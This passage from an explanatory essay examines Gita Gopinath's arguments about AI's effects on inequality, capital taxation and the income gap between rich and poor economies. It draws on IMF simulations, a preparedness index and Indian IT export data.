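Rockall and colleagues extended the analysis using survey data on 28,588 British workers. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in highly exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. In their baseline, they assume that exposure leads directly to displacement, so AI hurts high earners most. They then add complementarity and, separately, let firms decide how much AI to adopt.

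The table gives the results. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 100, where one person has everything.

| Scenario | Wage Gini (points) | Wealth Gini (points) | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, displacement only | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
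| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI, displacement only, firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

In the last row, firms adopt much more AI because replacing expensive workers saves them the most money. The labour share falls by 10.2 percentage points, and although output grows by a fifth, the average wage falls slightly. Here the fall in the labour share is a result of the model, but it depends on the further assumption that the cost of adopting AI drops by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014.

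The models give different results for wage inequality. With strong complementarity, it rises in the staff note but still falls slightly in the 2025 paper. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which uses a different model, inequality grows during the transition to AI because some workers are perfect substitutes for AI and their wages fall with the price of AI.

There is also some reason to doubt the baseline in which AI hits high earners hardest, because it ignores complementarity. In the staff note, the jobs most at risk are spread fairly evenly across incomes once complementarity is taken into account. In an annex, Cazzaniga and colleagues tried a version in which displacement affects everyone equally and complementarity favours top earners, and both labour-income and wealth inequality rose. That version is closer to their evidence about who holds which jobs and to the polarised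 outcome Gopinath described.

### Capital, taxes and unrest

By 2026 Gopinath was talking less about which wages AI would lower and more about what would happen if workers as a group lost out. In a World Economic Forum (2026) podcast recorded at Davos that January, she said a very rapid transformation could shrink the middle class and lead to civil conflict, because people would not "stay quiet" while many lost their jobs. She called the timing quite uncertain. She said AI might be making it harder for young people to find work, but that others were using it to start businesses sooner.

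At the Harvard panel in March (transcript introduced by DeSmith), Gopinath cited the economist Atif Mian and said that demand can be too weak when a few people receive most of the income, and that AI could produce the same result. The usual reasoning is that rich people spend a smaller share of their income.

She also made a case for taxing capital income more heavily. Governments now raise most of their income-tax revenue from labour, and she accepted that there are good reasons to keep taxes on capital low. But she argued that if AI moved a lot more income from workers to owners, governments could not pay for their existing social programmes without a higher capital income tax. She preferred this to a wealth tax because the revenue would be more predictable. She admitted that capital income is hard to tax and that much of it already goes untaxed. She did not think countries would make this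 change without "huge amounts of social turmoil".

Her argument depends on a condition that has only partly to do with AI. Carmen Reinhart, another economist on the panel, said the American labour share had fallen by a little over 10 percent since the Second World War, and faster since the 2008 crisis. Most of that decline came before generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that AI "may" shift earnings from labour to capital.

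Rockall and colleagues simulated a 15 percent capital tax, with the proceeds paid out equally to all households. The tax lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and the Gini for wages plus the payments by 3.4. But it also cut output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent, compared with an economy that adopted AI without the tax. Output would end up about 12 percent lower than before AI arrived (1.207 × 0.731 ≈ 0.88).

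Those losses are a poor guide to the effects of Gopinath's proposal, because the simulated tax makes all capital, including ordinary machinery, 15 percent more expensive for firms. She spoke of taxing the income people receive from capital and collecting that tax more effectively. The simulation still supports her remark that there are good reasons to keep such taxes low. If investors respond strongly to a tax, workers pay part of it through lower wages.

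Dani Rodrik, the third economist on the panel, was more interested in how firms use AI. A factory robot is meant to replace a worker, he said, but AI can in principle make the knowledge of experienced professionals available to people with less training. The customer-support study is an example of this. Rodrik doubted that it would happen widely while big technology companies were left to decide how AI develops. He wanted governments to regulate AI, and employers to use it to give workers more autonomy and a bigger part in management, instead of dividing up their work to get the most out of them.

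A capital income tax would redistribute the gains after firms had made those choices, while Rodrik wants to change the choices. His approach could protect jobs as well as incomes, but it is harder to write into law. Autonomy may also not be enough. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment were free to use ChatGPT however they liked, and many handed in what it wrote without editing it.

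## Gaps between rich and poor economies

Poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI than rich ones, yet Gopinath thinks AI could make it harder for them to catch up. Economists call this process income convergence, in which poorer economies grow faster than richer ones and the gap in income per person narrows. Convergence can slow even while incomes rise everywhere. Suppose incomes grow by 5 percent a year in a poor country and 2 percent in a rich one. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the poor country and 0.5 in the rich one, the difference in growth shrinks from 3 points to 2.7.

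In her December 2023 essay, Gopinath gave two reasons to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor economies. Countries with a lot of farm work face less immediate disruption, but they have fewer chances to become more productive with AI. Over time, they could also lose the service work that rich countries now send abroad. Either problem can occur without the other. Malawi, for example, can miss the gains from AI without having call centres to lose, and a country that uses AI well can still lose its foreign customers.

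### Missed gains

India is her usual example. According to Sharma, Gopinath said at Davos in January 2024 that AI would do little harm to India's labour market because so many people work in agriculture, but that India was also "missing out on the positive effect". She said the countries that would benefit were those with skilled people, room to innovate, good digital infrastructure and the right regulation.

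These correspond to the four parts of the AI Preparedness Index, which Cazzaniga and colleagues built for their staff note. Each part combines several published indicators, on matters such as internet access, research spending and social protection. To make them comparable, the economists rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

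The index is the average of its four parts, and each part is the average of its indicators. A score of 0.5 describes a country's position relative to others and does not mean that the country is half ready for AI.

The table shows scores from *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). Each part of a score is at most 0.25, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

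| Country | Digital infrastructure | Innovation and economic integration | Skills and labour policies | Regulation and ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Denmark | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| United States | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Germany | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
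| India | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Nigeria | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

At Davos, Gopinath named the United States, Singapore, Denmark and Germany as leaders and put India "in the middle of the pack" among emerging markets, and the scores support both claims.

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can hide a serious weakness in one area, though they got almost the same results with a different weighting method. A bigger limitation is that the index measures the conditions for using AI, not how much people use it. India's middling score has not kept Indians from using AI. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026) that India is the second-largest market for both Claude and ChatGPT, though that partly reflects a population of 1.4 billion, and popular chatbots do not necessarily make firms more productive.

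In Geneva, Gopinath added that almost a quarter of young people in emerging market and middle-income countries were not in employment, education or training. She called them "exceptionally ill-prepared" for rapid changes to jobs, according to the IMF text. The exposure figures cover only people with jobs, so they exclude these young people.

### How much the gap could widen

Cerutti and colleagues turned the argument about missed gains into numbers. They started from the IMF's simulations of the British economy, in which AI raises productivity by 1.3 to 3.4 percent over ten years, and scaled those gains for other countries:

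productivity gain = UK gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (UK preparedness × UK exposure) × access

Access means the ability to obtain AI chips, data and technology, and it equals 1 for every region in the main scenarios. A rough comparison of India with the United States uses exposure of 26 percent for India and 60 percent for the United States. The British figures cancel out, so India's gain is (0.49 × 0.26) ÷ (0.77 × 0.60), or about 28 percent of the American gain. In the paper's optimistic scenario, American productivity rises by 4.3 percent, so India's would rise by about 1.2 percent.

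The economists did this calculation for groups of countries and three broad sectors, then fed the results into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Region | Optimistic scenario | Cautious scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
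| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging Asia and others, including India | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, but the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. In the optimistic scenario, emerging Asia's output relative to America's is about 2.3 percent lower than it would have been without AI (1.030 ÷ 1.054 ≈ 0.977). That is less than a quarter of a percent a year. India's economy has been growing several percentage points a year faster than America's, so a loss of this size would barely slow its convergence. It would matter more for poor countries that are hardly catching up.

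The model's formula assigns smaller gains to countries with less exposure to AI and less preparedness for it. Poor countries have less of both, so their smaller gains in the model follow from this assumption and are not evidence that they will gain less.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, looked at actual growth instead. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) used 2022–23 data on 16 industries in 56 economies. They found that industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and education, had an extra growth advantage in countries with high scores on the IMF's index of AI preparedness. When preparedness was one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one was about 2 percentage points wider. From this they estimated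 that AI raised annual growth in the average advanced economy by 0.6 percentage points more than in the least affected country. The estimated effect in emerging economies was about a third smaller.

These effects are surprisingly large for a single year in which many firms were only starting to try generative AI. The method allows for differences between countries and between industries, but finance and education may have done especially well in well-prepared countries for reasons unrelated to AI. On the other hand, Gambacorta and colleagues count Singapore as an emerging economy, which probably makes the gap between the two groups look smaller than under the IMF's classification.

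### Is offshored work going home?

Gopinath also warned that AI could cause developing countries to lose their traditional competitive advantage in trade, and with it a way of catching up with rich economies. Her essay gave the example of Indian call centres. Western companies send work to India largely because wages are lower there. If AI can answer the phone, wages matter much less, and a company may as well run the service at home.

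The IMF's exposure figures are not a test of this, because Cazzaniga and colleagues left out trade links between countries. A call-centre worker in Bangalore counts the same whether the customers are in Mumbai or Chicago. They mentioned that call-centre work could return to rich countries and that capital could flow there, but did not estimate either effect.

Cerutti and colleagues did include trade, but their model is also a poor test. They classed administrative and support services, which include call centres, as not traded internationally. They also assumed that buyers of AI-intensive goods and services, including IT, do not easily switch between foreign and domestic suppliers, whereas Gopinath worries that they will.

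Export figures are more useful, and so far they do not show work leaving India on a large scale. Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26* (2026) reports on a central bank survey whose respondents account for about 89 percent of these exports. The 8.2 percent growth was slightly faster than the previous year's 7.3 percent, reported in JKBFSL's *Exports of software services by Indian companies gain 7.3%* (2025). Exports to the United States grew by about 11 percent, according to Huxiu, and the American share of the total rose from 52.9 to 54.1 percent. That share should have fallen if American companies were taking large amounts of work home.

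Huxiu reports that, within this total, exports of IT services grew by 12 percent while business process outsourcing hardly grew. The latter category includes call centres, but its largest part is accounting, bookkeeping and tax work, according to the central bank, as reported in IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026). Huxiu also says that clients are demanding lower prices and shorter contracts, and that AI has let some of them take work back in-house. If Gopinath's argument is right, we would expect exports of routine office work to be flat early on, but one year of weak growth could have other causes.

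Some work is also moving from Indian contractors to offices that multinationals have set up in India, known as global capability centres. Huxiu says these centres employ 2.36 million people and earn about $100 billion. This shift may help explain the headline of Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The article cites figures from Nasscom, an industry association, that put India's technology exports at $264.4 billion in the 2025–26 financial year, up from $233.3 billion. Nasscom's total is broader than the central bank's.

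Rising exports do not guarantee rising employment. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT firms, has cut about 12,200 jobs, according to Huxiu, and the biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer new graduates, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026). The pattern resembles that in America, where young people have lost out while total employment has held up. Only a small share of India's workers are directly affected, since IT employs around 6 million people, or 1 percent of all workers, according to The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). Goldman Sachs does not expect widespread job losses in India but sees greater risks in IT and call centres, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Unlikely To Cause Widespread Job Losses In India*.

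AI could also make offshoring more attractive. In the customer-support study Gopinath cited, the assistant improved agents' English, particularly among agents abroad. Cazzaniga and colleagues note that, with enough investment, AI might let poorer countries do a wider range of work for foreign clients. India is well placed for this because it has experienced engineers and established customers. But a poorer country hoping to build a new export industry on call centres may find less of that work available.

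### How AI could help poorer countries catch up

Supporters of a more hopeful view often point to mobile phones. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a service that let Kenyans send, save and borrow money by phone without waiting for bank branches to reach their villages. Its popularity led to better mobile coverage and internet access. AI might similarly give people some of the help they would otherwise get from professionals who are in short supply. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that it could assist with diagnosis where medical staff are scarce, offer personalised lessons where teachers are scarce, and help farmers predict yields and spot pests. In Geneva, Gopinath made a similar point about teachers.

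The argument about missed gains has a gap, because the exposure figures count only existing jobs. A village without a doctor has no doctor's job to add to the country's exposure, although its people might benefit more from a medical chatbot than people in Copenhagen would. The IMF's estimates make gains proportional to exposure, so they leave out this benefit, though its size is uncertain. M-Pesa replaced a missing bank branch, but a diagnosis is of limited use without medicines or a clinic to provide treatment.

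Georgieva thinks India has a good foundation. In an interview in Business Today (*Labour Market Faces an AI Tsunami, says IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva*), she praised its digital identity system, which covers 1.4 billion people, and its plans for sector-specific AI models. She thought other developing countries might find this approach more useful than America's. Her praise is hard to reconcile with the IMF index, which gives India only 0.11 out of 0.25 for digital infrastructure, less than Brazil or Vietnam. The index may miss some of what India has built, or a good identity system may not make up for poor connections and equipment.

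Bloomberg Economics is also more optimistic than the IMF model. Its chief economist, Tom Orlik, said AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to India's growth, as reported in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026). At that upper limit, the gain over ten years would be roughly three times the 3 percent in the IMF's optimistic scenario for emerging Asia. AI would speed up India's convergence with rich countries only if India gained more from it than they did.

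Gopinath's recent comments on India have focused more on what its government should do. In a 2026 interview with the Financial Times, quoted by Eastern Eye, she said that starting a business in India was still complicated and that this was "even more consequential now than it was before AI". India has relied heavily on software services for good jobs. If software firms hire fewer people, new businesses will have to employ the rest, and regulations that delay those businesses will do more harm. The fall in graduate hiring suggests that she is right to treat this as urgent.

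She also told the Indian news agency ANI in 2026 that AI "can be net positive for India", as Asianet Newsable reported. She was listing things that would attract foreign investment and support the rupee, including easier rules for business and "a positive story on AI", rather than making a forecast. The remark was still more hopeful than her 2023 essay, which said little about how India might benefit overall.

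### Her proposals for international cooperation

Gopinath's 2023 essay called for open flows of processors and data, investment in digital infrastructure and skills, and common rules. She wanted the IMF and similar institutions to promote these open flows and investments through their advice to governments, and to give countries a place to compare policies. She wrote that governments should keep investing public money in AI but avoid protectionism.

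Cerutti and colleagues simulated what would happen if access to AI technology were halved in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. Those countries' output gains fell by about 1 percentage point on average, and the American gain was then more than three times that of low-income countries. The economists chose the size of the restriction, so the simulation estimates its effect but not its likelihood. The obstacle to open access is political. In early 2025, the United States was reportedly planning to limit exports of advanced AI chips by country and company for national security reasons, which free-trade arguments rarely overcome.

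Digital investment would also help but would not close the gap. In another simulation, the economists raised each poorer country's preparedness to the level of the best in its group. For emerging Asia, this meant going from 0.50 to 0.63, Malaysia's score. Poorer regions gained more than they did without the increase, but still less than rich ones. Many low-income countries could not afford to improve this much, and Cazzaniga and colleagues advise them to focus on projects with high returns.

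Gopinath suggested developing common AI rules through a shared framework like the Paris Agreement on climate change and an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. She feared that if the European Union, the United States, Britain and China each set their own rules, the benefits of AI would spread more slowly and rivalries would grow. Compatible rules would let a small company in Nairobi sell the same product in several markets, but no one has estimated how much this would help poor economies catch up with rich ones.

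All three measures are meant to help poorer countries use AI. None would stop a bank in London from replacing its Indian call centre with software, and open flows of data might make that easier. Countries that lose work this way would have to rely on the domestic policies Gopinath recommends: training, unemployment insurance and, in India's case, making it easier to start a business.
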